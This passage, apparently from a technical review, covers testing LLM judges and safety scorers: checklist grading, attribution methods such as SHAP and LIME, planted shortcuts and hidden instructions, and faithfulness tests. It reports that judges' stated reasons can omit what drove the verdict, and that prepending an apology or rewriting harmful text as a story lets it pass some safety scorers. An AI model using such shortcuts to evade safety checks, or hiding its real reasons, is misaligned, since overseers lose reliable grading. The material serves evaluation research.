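| What the judge received | Correct reports passed |
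|---|---|
| No checks, only a request for a verdict | 100% |
| 6 hand-written checks | 95.8% |
| The same 6 checks as one paragraph | 97.9% |
| 4 model-written checks | 20.8% |
| 8 model-written checks | 2.1% |
| 12 model-written checks | 4.2% |
| The same 12 checks as one paragraph | 4.2% |

The six hand-written checks and the twelve model-written checks both caught all 48 flawed reports. Without any checks, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a weakness. Changing the judge between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus made little difference. Across the three, the hand-written checks passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports, and the model-written checks passed 0% to 4.2%.

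Most of the model-written checks that failed correct reports tested for things the task did not require, such as a recommendation to switch off anonymous access. Small errors also add up when an output must pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of correct outputs pass all ten.

Accuracy can hide this problem. One model-written draft passed 5.6% of the correct reports and caught 98.6% of the flawed ones. It would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% accurate, close to chance, on a balanced set.

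The choice of judge did matter when judges rated reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The rule for combining answers mattered too, since allowing one failed check raised the draft's pass rate from 5.6% to 69.4%.

They repeated the experiment on two public datasets with human labels. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers and summaries stick to their sources, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the faithful responses without a checklist and 41.2% with ten general checks. When the ten checks were written as one paragraph, it passed 75.0%, so the format made a large difference here. The effect was smaller on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, where the pass rate for consistent summaries fell from 91.1% to 76.7%.

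### Using attribution to control revisions

Developers often ask a model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had Opus, Sonnet and Haiku do this for four rounds, starting from two checklists: the hand-written one, and the model-written draft that Opus had already revised once using 36 labelled reports. That revision had raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to at least 80.6%. The revised draft included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the environment.

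Starting from the hand-written list, Opus's revisions cut the pass rate for correct reports from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Haiku's cut it to 5.6% and Sonnet's to 63.9%. The revised lists required advice on repairs far more often. In one environment, three of Opus's nine checks failed all three correct reports, so each had a blame of 1.0. The shared blame reveals the problem. Leave-one-out would have missed it, because if any one of these checks were deleted, the other two would still have failed every correct report.

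Starting from the label-taught list, Opus deleted the open question in nearly every environment and called it vague in one of its notes. The checklist's catch rate for omissions its author had not anticipated fell from 100% to 25.0% in one Opus run and 8.3% in the other. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a closed list, and its final catch rate was 25.0%.

Over all the revisions, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame. But the starting lists had few bad checks to delete, since the hand-written checks had a total blame of only 1.0. Deletions were also identified by text similarity, so some of the 78 may survive in different wording. In the storage environment, for example, five of the six hand-written checks counted as deleted after two rounds, although Opus wrote in its notes that it had merged two of them. The falls in the pass and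 catch rates are stronger evidence of damage.

Asgari and colleagues then compared four gates, which are rules for accepting or rejecting a revision. They applied them to the ten series of revisions in which the models could do more than delete or merge checks:

| Gate | Rule | Correct reports passed, hand-written list (95.8% at the start) | Unanticipated omissions caught, label-taught list (100% at the start) |
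|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Reject the whole revision if results on labelled reports get clearly worse | 70.8% in one series, unchanged in the others | 100% |
| Freeze | Keep every check that came from a person or from labels, and block new checks that fail over half of all reports | 83.3% in one series | 100% |
| Attribution | Keep checks with a unique catch, and block new checks with any blame | 83.3–100% | 25–50% |
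| Attribution and freeze | Apply both sets of rules | 91.7–95.8% | 100% |

Attribution alone failed to protect the open question because there was too little evidence that the question was useful. To keep the test fair, the gate could not use the label of the report it was being tested on. Each environment had only one report with an unanticipated omission, so when the gate was tested on that report, no other label showed the question's value. A check with no credit may be useless, or the labelled data may lack the flaw the check is meant to catch. The freeze protected the question regardless of its credit.

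The combined gate still failed in one series, where Sonnet had reworded the open question so much that the software treated it as a new check. The pass rate for correct reports fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. On RAGTruth, the combined gate kept the label-taught list at its starting pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 48.2% without a gate. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half of the loss.

The combined gate mostly preserved the starting quality, so a developer who had refused every revision would have done about as well. The clearest improvement came from the attribution gate on one RAGTruth series, where the pass rate rose from 71.4% to 85.7% and the catch rate from 89.3% to 92.9%. The gate's rules also don't need fractional Shapley values. They depend on just two things, whether a check is the only one to catch a flaw and whether it fails any correct output, and a developer can read both directly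 from the judge's answers.

All the judges, checklist writers and revisers were Claude models, so the small effect of changing the judge may not hold across model families. The security reports were synthetic, and most comparisons involved only 24 to 36 correct reports. None of the three tasks involved grading responses for harm.

### Explaining a judge that has no checklist

When a judge gives only an overall verdict, the features used to explain it can be general qualities of the response, such as clarity or correctness. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to choose between two responses in 50,013 pairs and, in separate calls, to say which response had more of each of 87 qualities. It then fitted a weighted sum for each judge that predicts the overall choice from the judge's answers about the qualities. The weighted sum is a surrogate for the judge's behavior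 over the whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a surrogate for a single text.

The surrogates predicted about 82% of the choices. The weights were similar when Cao and colleagues fitted them to different halves of a judge's data, but they differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. After the researchers excluded two judges with strong position bias and any answers that changed with the order of the responses, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons. On harmfulness, they agreed 91.5% of the time.

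This result helps explain why the choice of judge made so little difference with the checklists of Asgari and colleagues. When every check must pass, the judge cannot weight some checks more than others, so two judges that give the same answers must reach the same verdict.

Cao and colleagues say the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation. A judge may prefer clear responses because they are usually also correct, and the fit can't always separate the effects of clarity and correctness. The study used 182.7 million calls for the quality comparisons, though a developer with one judge and a few qualities would need far fewer.

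### The judge's own reasons

A developer can also ask the judge to explain its verdict. This takes at most one extra call, and the explanation can include information that word weights can't, such as that a threat is a quotation. But the judge generates the explanation like any other text, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests this by attaching extra information to responses without changing their wording. It measures how often swapping this information between the responses changes the verdict, and how often the judge's justification mentions it. It concludes that verdicts are often consistent but influenced by information the justifications leave out. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) summarises earlier work that found the same pattern outside grading, where models used hidden hints to answer questions but left them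 out of their written reasoning. Newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned such hints. These results show that an explanation can omit something that influenced the answer, but not that the reasons a model does give had no effect.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared written explanations with attributions. They asked two language models to rank the parts of a news article by their importance to the summary the model had written, then removed the top-ranked parts. For Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, C-LIME scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5 on one dataset when the measure was log-probability. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, C-LIME's lead was smaller, at 12.7 to 10.5 on that dataset and 14.1 to 13.5 on another, where leave-one-out tied with the model's own ranking. The test favours attribution methods because they calculate their rankings from the effects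 of removing text. Still, a developer who wants to know which passages affect an output has little reason to prefer the model's own account if they can make the extra model calls that attribution requires.

A judge's reasons can also contain accurate observations and still support the wrong verdict. In the master's thesis *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) asked a small judge to pick out DistilBART's summary from five candidates. In one case, the judge correctly described DistilBART's style as concise and plain, then attributed those qualities to a summary by Llama 3. It chose correctly 6.4% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing. With MExGen attributions added to the same prompt, it reached 8.6% at best, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. It nearly always preferred Llama 3's more fluent summaries.

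A checklist makes part of the judge's reasoning easier to verify. If one failed check is enough to fail the output, a No to any check does cause the failure, whereas a sentence in a free-form explanation may have played no part in the verdict. The answer to each check can still depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the response. Developers can test a suspicious answer by running the check several times with the passage the judge cites and several times without it, because a single changed answer may be noise.

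## How can a developer test whether an attribution is faithful to the scorer?

The most common test is to mask the words that an attribution ranks highest and see how far the score falls. This takes little compute and works on any scorer, but the result depends partly on how the scorer handles text with gaps. A more convincing test uses a case where the developer already knows what the scorer relies on. The developer can create one by planting a shortcut, or find one with a controlled edit, which is a deliberate change to one aspect of a text.

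### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two measures. Let f(x) be the score of the complete text and r the words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

To measure comprehensiveness, the developer masks the top-ranked words. A large fall in the score suggests that the attribution is faithful. To measure sufficiency, the developer keeps only those words, and a small fall suggests the same. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the words were sufficient.

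Take again the scorer that relies on the opening words "How do I", and suppose that it gives "How do I kill my neighbour?" a score of 0.95. One explanation ranks "kill", "my" and "neighbour" highest, and another ranks "How", "do" and "I" highest. The scorer returns 0.90 for "How do I" alone and 0.20 for "kill my neighbour" alone (all these scores are invented):

| Top-ranked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
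|---|---|---|
| "kill my neighbour" | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| "How do I" | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |

The explanation that looks right fails on both measures, and the one that looks absurd passes.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. If two sentences in a response give the same dangerous instruction, masking one of them may barely change the score, as with leave-one-out. An explanation that names only that sentence then has a comprehensiveness near 0, which is bad, but its sufficiency may also be near 0, which is good. A developer who computed only comprehensiveness would conclude that the scorer had ignored the sentence.

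The result also depends on how many words are masked. DeYoung and colleagues mask the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and average the falls in the score, counting the unmasked text as a sixth case with a fall of 0. Falls of 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60 would give 1.37 ÷ 6, or about 0.23.

That number means little without a comparison, since removing half the words from almost any text changes its score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also ranked the words at random, which Islam and Surdeanu's masking test did not do. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. LIME did better than random on both measures on all seven datasets. The study did not test SHAP. LIME has an advantage on these measures because it also works by masking words.

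The same experiment showed that an explanation can be more plausible without being more faithful. On the film reviews, a ranking based on attention (weights that a neural network computes internally) matched the words people had marked much better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but its comprehensiveness was only 0.129. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), even the words that people mark may do poorly on deletion tests.

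### Texts the scorer has never seen

Deletion tests share LIME's problem of relying on the scorer's output for broken sentences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this output is an extrapolation, so the score may fall because the masked text is strange, not because the missing words were important. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) adds that models may react very differently to degenerate texts. Higher comprehensiveness for one scorer than for another therefore doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful.

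Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can also be gamed. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's scores on both measures without changing its predictions or explanations on normal texts. They exploited the visible differences between a normal text, an explanation on its own and the text that remains when the explanation is removed. A crude version would be a scorer that returns a low score whenever a few words are missing and a high score whenever most are missing. Any short explanation of a flagged prompt would then do very well on both measures, whichever words it named.

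One proposed repair, called ROAR, is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises a later objection that the shape of the gaps can reveal the label. For example, if the explanation masks a word near the start of unsafe prompts and near the end of safe ones, the retrained model can predict the label from the gap's position. Retraining is also of little use for an audit, because the developer is then testing a different scorer from the one in service.

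Another repair is to fill the gaps with plausible words, as LIME-LLM does. This requires a second model or a collection of texts, which the developer also has to check. A replacement may also have some of the same effect on the score as the original word. If "murder" replaces "kill", the score will stay high and a correct explanation will look unfaithful.

*ICE* (2026) compared attributions with random baselines under different ways of removing words. The results differed by up to 44 percentage points, so testing with only one way of removing words is not enough. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that deleted words, the attributions did worse than the random baseline. These attributions used the models' attention and gradients, so the figures don't measure how often SHAP or LIME would fail.

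Soft masking removes only part of each word. The scorer represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and soft masking sets some of these numbers to zero at random. If the attribution gives a word an importance of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the test for comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − s, and the test for sufficiency keeps it with probability s. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses this method to keep the altered inputs closer to real ones. *Noiser* (2025) gives another reason for it: complete removal treats all the removed words alike, even if the attribution gave one of them ten times as much credit as another.

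Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built soft masking into *EvalxNLP*, a tool for comparing explanation methods. In their case study on film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, while SHAP agreed best with the words that people had marked. A developer who chose the method with the most sensible-looking highlights would have chosen SHAP. But soft masking needs access to the scorer's internals, which rules out most commercial judges, and a partly erased embedding is also unlike the scorer's usual inputs.

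Researchers still disagree about deletion tests. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects them as unreliable, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses them and extends them to pairs of words and longer passages. The 2026 paper equalises the number of tokens masked for each kind of explanation, because masking more text would give one kind an advantage.

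Deletion tests seem most useful for rejecting bad attributions. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) sets a sensible minimum requirement that masking the supposedly important words must hurt the model's performance more than masking the same number of random words. The developer should also mask words differently from the way the explanation method did. If SHAP replaced words with ellipses and the scorer responds oddly to ellipses, a deletion test that also uses ellipses will make SHAP's mistaken attribution look correct.

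### Tests on unaltered texts

A developer can avoid broken text by checking the explanation against real prompts. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) reason that if a scorer flags one prompt because it contains "kill", it should flag other prompts that contain "kill". If it flags only 60 of 200 such prompts, the explanation holds 30% of the time and must be missing something. They call this property sufficiency too, but it differs from the measure defined in *ERASER*.

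This works for an explanation that highlights words. A list of SHAP or LIME weights doesn't include a rule for which other texts it applies to, so Dasgupta and colleagues examine only whether two inputs with the same explanation always get the same prediction. They prove that SHAP has this property and LIME does not. SHAP has it because its attributions and the starting score add up to the model's output.

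The proof may not apply to text, because it assumes one starting score for all inputs, and the score of a fully masked prompt may vary with the prompt's length. Like stability, the property is weak evidence of faithfulness by itself, since a method that always credited the first word could have it.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created classifiers whose reasons they knew. They started with two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and proceeded as follows:

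1. Copy randomly chosen texts and insert made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which appear nowhere in the original data.
2. Label each copy according to its tokens, whatever the text says, and add the copies to the training data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train a classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts in which only the planted tokens predict the label.
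5. Run each attribution method and check whether it ranks the planted tokens highest.

The fourth step is to confirm that the classifier has learned the shortcut. The classifiers trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Accuracy on the original task hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at ordinary test results would not have noticed the shortcut.

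The shortcuts came in three forms. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the "token in context" form, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" form, both tokens are present and their order decides. For BERT on the toxicity data, the share of planted tokens that each method put at the top of its ranking was:

| Shortcut | LIME, 100 altered texts | LIME, 3,000 altered texts | Gradient size |
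|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Token in context | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

LIME always found the single planted token when it had enough altered texts. For a token in context, it found little more than half of the planted tokens. A method that always found one of the two tokens and missed the other would get about the same result. In that case, a developer would see a suspicious word but not the condition that makes it matter.

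The best attribution method for one scorer can be a poor choice for another. The gradient method, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each token's embedding, was nearly perfect on BERT. On an LSTM, an older type of neural network, it scored only 0.37, 0.54 and 0.56 on the same three toxicity tests, while LIME scored 1.00, 0.85 and 0.66.

LIME's settings also affected its results. On short film reviews with a token in context, LIME found 88% of the planted tokens when it replaced words with BERT's symbol for an unknown word, but 62% when it used BERT's mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word symbol, but not the mask symbol, during training on the task. Deleting words, which is the LIME library's default for text, gave worse results on average than replacing them.

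Each result comes from a single trained model, and SHAP was not tested. A made-up token that always determines the label is easier to detect than a real shortcut such as "yall", which has its own meaning and predicts the label only some of the time. Missing a planted token is therefore strong evidence against a method, but a method that finds one may still miss real shortcuts.

### Planting behaviour through instructions

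Most developers can't retrain a large language model to plant a shortcut, but they can give it hidden instructions. Sovrano (2025) did this with three GPT models and two Llama models in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* and tested whether SHAP could find what triggered the instructions.

Each model explained thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. It also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as how common, positive or controversial the topic is. Sovrano's software then added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a certain condition.

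In the simplest condition, which used one rating, the model had to explain the most common topics in several paragraphs and all others in a single sentence. A harder condition combined two ratings, so that uncommon topics with at least moderately positive ratings got long explanations, and very positive ones also got a negative slant. The hardest condition added convoluted language for topics rated 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity, but not 2 or 4. There were 14 planted behaviours, counting each affected property of the output, such as length or readability, separately.

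Sovrano used SHAP to identify the ratings behind each behaviour, so the features were the 11 ratings rather than words. Sovrano then combined the attributions for all topics into one ranking. When SHAP needed an altered input, the software used a real topic with similar ratings, which avoided unfamiliar inputs and further model calls.

SHAP ranked a relevant rating first in 42% of cases for each GPT model and 33% for each Llama model. A random ranking would do so in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on whether one, two or three of the 11 ratings mattered. SHAP did better than chance, but a developer who trusted the top-ranked feature would usually have been misled. Difficulty made little difference, with averages of 40% for conditions on one rating, 40% for combinations and 37% for the hardest group. If a relevant rating in second place counts as half a success, one in third place as a third,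 and so on down to tenth place, the scores rise to between 51% and 62%.

Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP's feature ranking to guide a search for explicit rules, such as "common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5". Its top rule matched the planted condition exactly in 57% of cases on average, ranging from 36% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79% for GPT-4o. The same search without SHAP's ranking averaged 18%, so the rankings contained useful information even though the top feature was often wrong.

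SHAP may have missed some triggers because they had little effect on the language models' output. Bastings and colleagues showed that their classifiers followed the planted rule almost perfectly, but the models in Sovrano's experiment did so less reliably. On a scale from 0 to 1, the statistical link between how common a topic was and how long the explanation was came to 0.87 for GPT-4o mini and only 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B.

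The experiment studied how language models write, but its design would also suit a model used as a judge. The developer could add a line to the grading instructions, for example that any response mentioning a licensed professional counts as safe. After checking that the line changes the verdicts, the developer would run SHAP or LIME on a response containing such a mention and see whether that phrase receives the highest attribution.

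### Controlled edits

A judge may have shortcuts that nobody planted. To look for one, the developer can change something that should not affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from 2024 or earlier this way, using 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse.

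The most revealing edit added an apology to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content: "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." Models usually apologise when they refuse, so an apology predicts safety well in ordinary data. It is only a shortcut, though, because an apology doesn't make the text after it less harmful.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran two tests. In the first, the judge compared a response with the same response plus the apology and could declare a tie, which was the right answer. The result is the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the apology minus the percentage won by the version without it. The second test was more realistic. The judge compared responses from two different models, and the apology was added to all the responses of one of them. The result is the change in that model's win rate, in percentage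 points:

| Judge | Same response with and without apology | Responses from two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

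The figures in the first column are large partly because the responses differ only in the apology, so even a slight preference for it can decide every comparison. They measure how consistently a judge favours the apology, not how much weight it carries. When the responses also differ in content, the content usually determines which one wins. A shift of 15 points is still far more than noise, since repeating the same comparisons changed win rates by less than one point. It could easily reverse the order of two models in a safety ranking.

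Measuring agreement with human annotators did not reveal the problem. Agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, and judges with higher agreement were not consistently more resistant to the edits. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than single judges, but apologies still affected its judgments.

An edit is only a fair test if the correct verdict stays the same. That is easy to accept for a sentence placed in front of an unchanged response, but less obvious for rewritten texts such as the stories of Eiras and colleagues. Besides stories, they tested bullet points and a formal news style, and human annotators' labels again matched the originals, in 100% and 99% of cases. The share of harmful responses that each scorer missed nevertheless changed:

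| Scorer | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful responses, a two-point change is a single response, so only the larger changes mean much. LLaMA Guard made a different mistake on stories, wrongly flagging 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. Style alone can therefore change a scorer's error rate. But rewriting, like LLiMe's free paraphrasing, changes too many things at once to show which of them misled the scorer. The apology edit avoids this problem by adding only one sentence.

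No one seems to have published a repeat of the apology test with newer judges. The closest study is *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which covers 12 biases and finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other judges remain highly susceptible to several of them, but it does not test apologies or focus on safety. Controlled edits are used more widely, though. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) applies them to judges of code, and *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changes spelling and punctuation in texts that four judges, including Gemma 4 12B, assess for social bias. The latter assumes that the original labels still hold, without checking each altered text.

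### Using the apology to test SHAP and LIME

The result of a controlled edit, which tests the judge, can also serve as the known answer in a test of an attribution method. One example is GPT-4 Turbo's comparison of a response with the same response plus the apology. The score is 1 if the judge picks the version with the apology, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it picks the version without it, averaged over both orders of presentation. The features are the apology and each of the other sentences.

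The developer should mask those other sentences in both responses at once, so that the apology remains the only difference between them. If a harmful sentence were missing from the apologetic version alone, that version would really be safer, and the developer would no longer know the right attribution.

Without the apology, the two responses are identical and the score should be 0.5. With it, GPT-4 Turbo's net preference of 97 points corresponds to an average score of 0.985. If that preference stays the same whichever other sentences are missing, the apology's correct Shapley value is +0.485 on average, and every other sentence's is 0. The apology's value would be −0.245 for Command R and −0.01 for Command R Plus.

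A method is much less likely to pass by accident if the test covers all three judges. If it gives the apology a large attribution for both GPT-4 Turbo and Command R Plus, whose scores the apology hardly changes, its attributions reflect the text rather than the judge. The signs and ranking of the attributions should be right, but their sizes may differ somewhat because an apology's effect on a judge's score may depend on what follows it, and because LIME's coefficients are not Shapley values.

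For five sentences plus the apology, exact Shapley values require 64 subsets, or 128 calls per judge to cover both orders. Leave-one-out needs far fewer calls, but it would automatically pass the test for the apology because removing that sentence undoes the edit. SHAP and LIME can fail the test because they also use versions with other sentences missing.

For a scorer that rates one response at a time, the developer would first measure how much adding an apology to the response changes the score. If the apology lowers the harm score from 0.80 to 0.55, it should receive a clearly negative attribution in the edited response.

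It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on SHAP or LIME. The judges whose reaction to apologies is known are all at least two years old, so a developer would first have to repeat the edit on the current judge.

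## What can these methods not tell a developer, even when computed exactly?

The exact SHAP value for "kill" in the Linux prompt is +0.333, which averages the word's effect across different combinations of the other words. "Kill" adds 0.70 to the score when it stands alone but only 0.10 beside "process" and "Linux". A developer can't recover either figure from the average, and more model calls would not help because the averaging discards this information.

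### Effects that depend on other words

To see the role of context, the developer can split the score into one effect for each word and one for each combination. "Kill" alone adds 0.70 to the starting score of 0.10, and "process" alone subtracts 0.05. If the two words acted separately, the scorer would return 0.75 for the pair. It returns 0.20, so the pair has a joint effect of −0.55. The same subtraction gives the other joint effects:

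| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| kill | +0.70 |
| process | −0.05 |
| Linux | −0.05 |
| kill, process | −0.55 |
| kill, Linux | −0.45 |
| process, Linux | +0.05 |
| kill, process, Linux | +0.40 |

Either technical word alone cancels more than half of the effect that "kill" has on the score. Adding the second therefore changes little, which is why the last row is +0.40. A word's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it belongs to. For "kill", that is 0.70 − 0.55/2 − 0.45/2 + 0.40/3 = 0.333.

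A Shapley interaction index summarises the joint behaviour of two features in one number. For features i and j, and a set S of other features, it starts from

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which is the part of their combined effect that the separate effects don't explain. The index then averages over all such sets:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! ÷ (n − 1)! ] × Δ(S)

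For "kill" and "process", Δ is −0.55 when "Linux" is masked and −0.15 when it is present, so the index, which averages the two, is −0.35. It is −0.25 for "kill" and "Linux" and +0.25 for "process" and "Linux". The index is still an average, but it shows that "process" weakens the effect of "kill", which single-word values do not show.

Without interaction terms, attributions can be uninformative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that multiplies independent inputs whose averages are zero. Every input gets the same Shapley value, whatever its size. If the two inputs are 10 and 1, the output is 10 and each input gets 5.

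A long text has too many combinations of words to test one by one. Twenty words form 190 pairs, while 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (2025) writes the score as a sum of terms, one for each combination of features, and assumes that only a few are large. It then uses techniques from the theory of error-correcting codes to find the large terms from a chosen set of masking patterns. The method handles more than 1,000 features, and in tests on sentiment and question answering it was more faithful than its competitors. It can fail when many combinations matter, and it may still need too many calls if the model is slow or expensive.

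*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX, needs a tenth as many model calls and is similarly faithful. It also points out that a test of SPEX on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, can't confirm that SPEX combined words correctly. The test compared SPEX's output with words that people had marked as supporting the answer, but those annotations are a flat list that doesn't show how the words combine. None of these tests involved a safety scorer.

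A developer who already suspects that two particular words interact doesn't need either method. Four scores are enough: one for the text with both words, one with each word alone, and one with neither.

### What a masked text should score

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how to score a text with some of its words removed, and the choice can determine whether a word gets any credit.

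Suppose that a scorer returns 0.9 if a response contains "cyanide" and 0.1 if it does not, and ignores everything else. In the developer's data, half the responses contain both "cyanide" and "lethal", and the other half contain neither. The developer wants to explain a response that contains both:

| Words known to be present | Expected score, correlation kept | Expected score, correlation broken |
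|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cyanide | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| lethal | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of "cyanide"** | **+0.2** | **+0.4** |
| **Shapley value of "lethal"** | **+0.2** | **0** |

The middle column uses the conditional value function. Responses that contain "lethal" always contain "cyanide", so knowing that "lethal" is present raises the expected score to 0.9. "Lethal" therefore gets half the credit, although the scorer doesn't use it. The right-hand column uses the interventional value function, which fills in "cyanide" at random whether or not "lethal" is present, so "lethal" correctly gets no credit.

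Now take a second scorer that looks only at "lethal" but gives every response in the data the same score as the first. The conditional values are again +0.2 and +0.2, so the developer can't learn from them which word either scorer uses. The interventional values switch to 0 and +0.4. But computing them requires scoring responses that contain one word without the other, and the data has no such responses. If the scorer gives them odd scores, those scores will affect the attributions.

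*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a numerical example of the first problem. A model returns y² and ignores x. One rare input has x = 5 and y = 5, and all the others have x = 1 and y = 1 or 2. For the rare input, the output is about 22.5 above average, and the conditional method gives x and y 11.25 each. This is because x = 5 and y = 5 occur only together, so either value identifies the input.

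They found the same fault in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten features in the data. The conditional method gave credit to the seven unused features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions, because each value now occurred only once and was enough to identify the patient. They prefer to replace each missing feature with its value in a fixed baseline input, which gives unused features an attribution of zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a suitable baseline is hard to choose, since even an input of all zeros can produce counterintuitive results.

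*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) also favours the interventional approach. Kumar and colleagues regard the choice as a catch-22. The interventional approach relies on inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, and they cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the attributions look fair.

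The conditional approach avoids such inputs, but it requires a good estimate of how all the features depend on one another. Its results also change when someone adds a redundant feature. Suppose checklist items A and B each raise the expected score by 0.6 on their own, and the two together raise it by 0.8. Each then gets a value of 0.4. If the developer adds item C, an exact copy of B, A's value falls to 0.333, while B and C get 0.233 each. The scores haven't changed, but A now looks less important than the information in B and C, which gets 0.467 in total.

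In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied that neither approach is right in general. They first considered loan applicants who want to know what to change. For each applicant, they set features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest attribution. The model's estimate of default risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because following the conditional ranking meant changing features that the model barely used.

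In their second case, they wanted to learn about biology rather than about a model. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. But they got similarly good results with interventional values by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

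Someone auditing a safety scorer is in the loan applicant's position and should normally use the interventional or the baseline approach. SHAP's standard text masker takes the baseline approach, replacing each missing word with a fixed placeholder. Filling the gaps with a language model, as LIME-LLM does, is closer to the conditional approach. If the word "lethal" leads the language model to fill a gap with "cyanide", the score stays high and "lethal" may get credit that it doesn't deserve. Credit for an unused feature is sometimes useful, though, because it can reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute that its developers deliberately left out, as Chen and colleagues point out.

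### Attributions and the effect of an edit

A positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, though developers often read it that way. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1, the output is 2, while the average output over all inputs is 0, so x gets an attribution of +2. But 2 is the model's maximum output, so any change to x would lower it.

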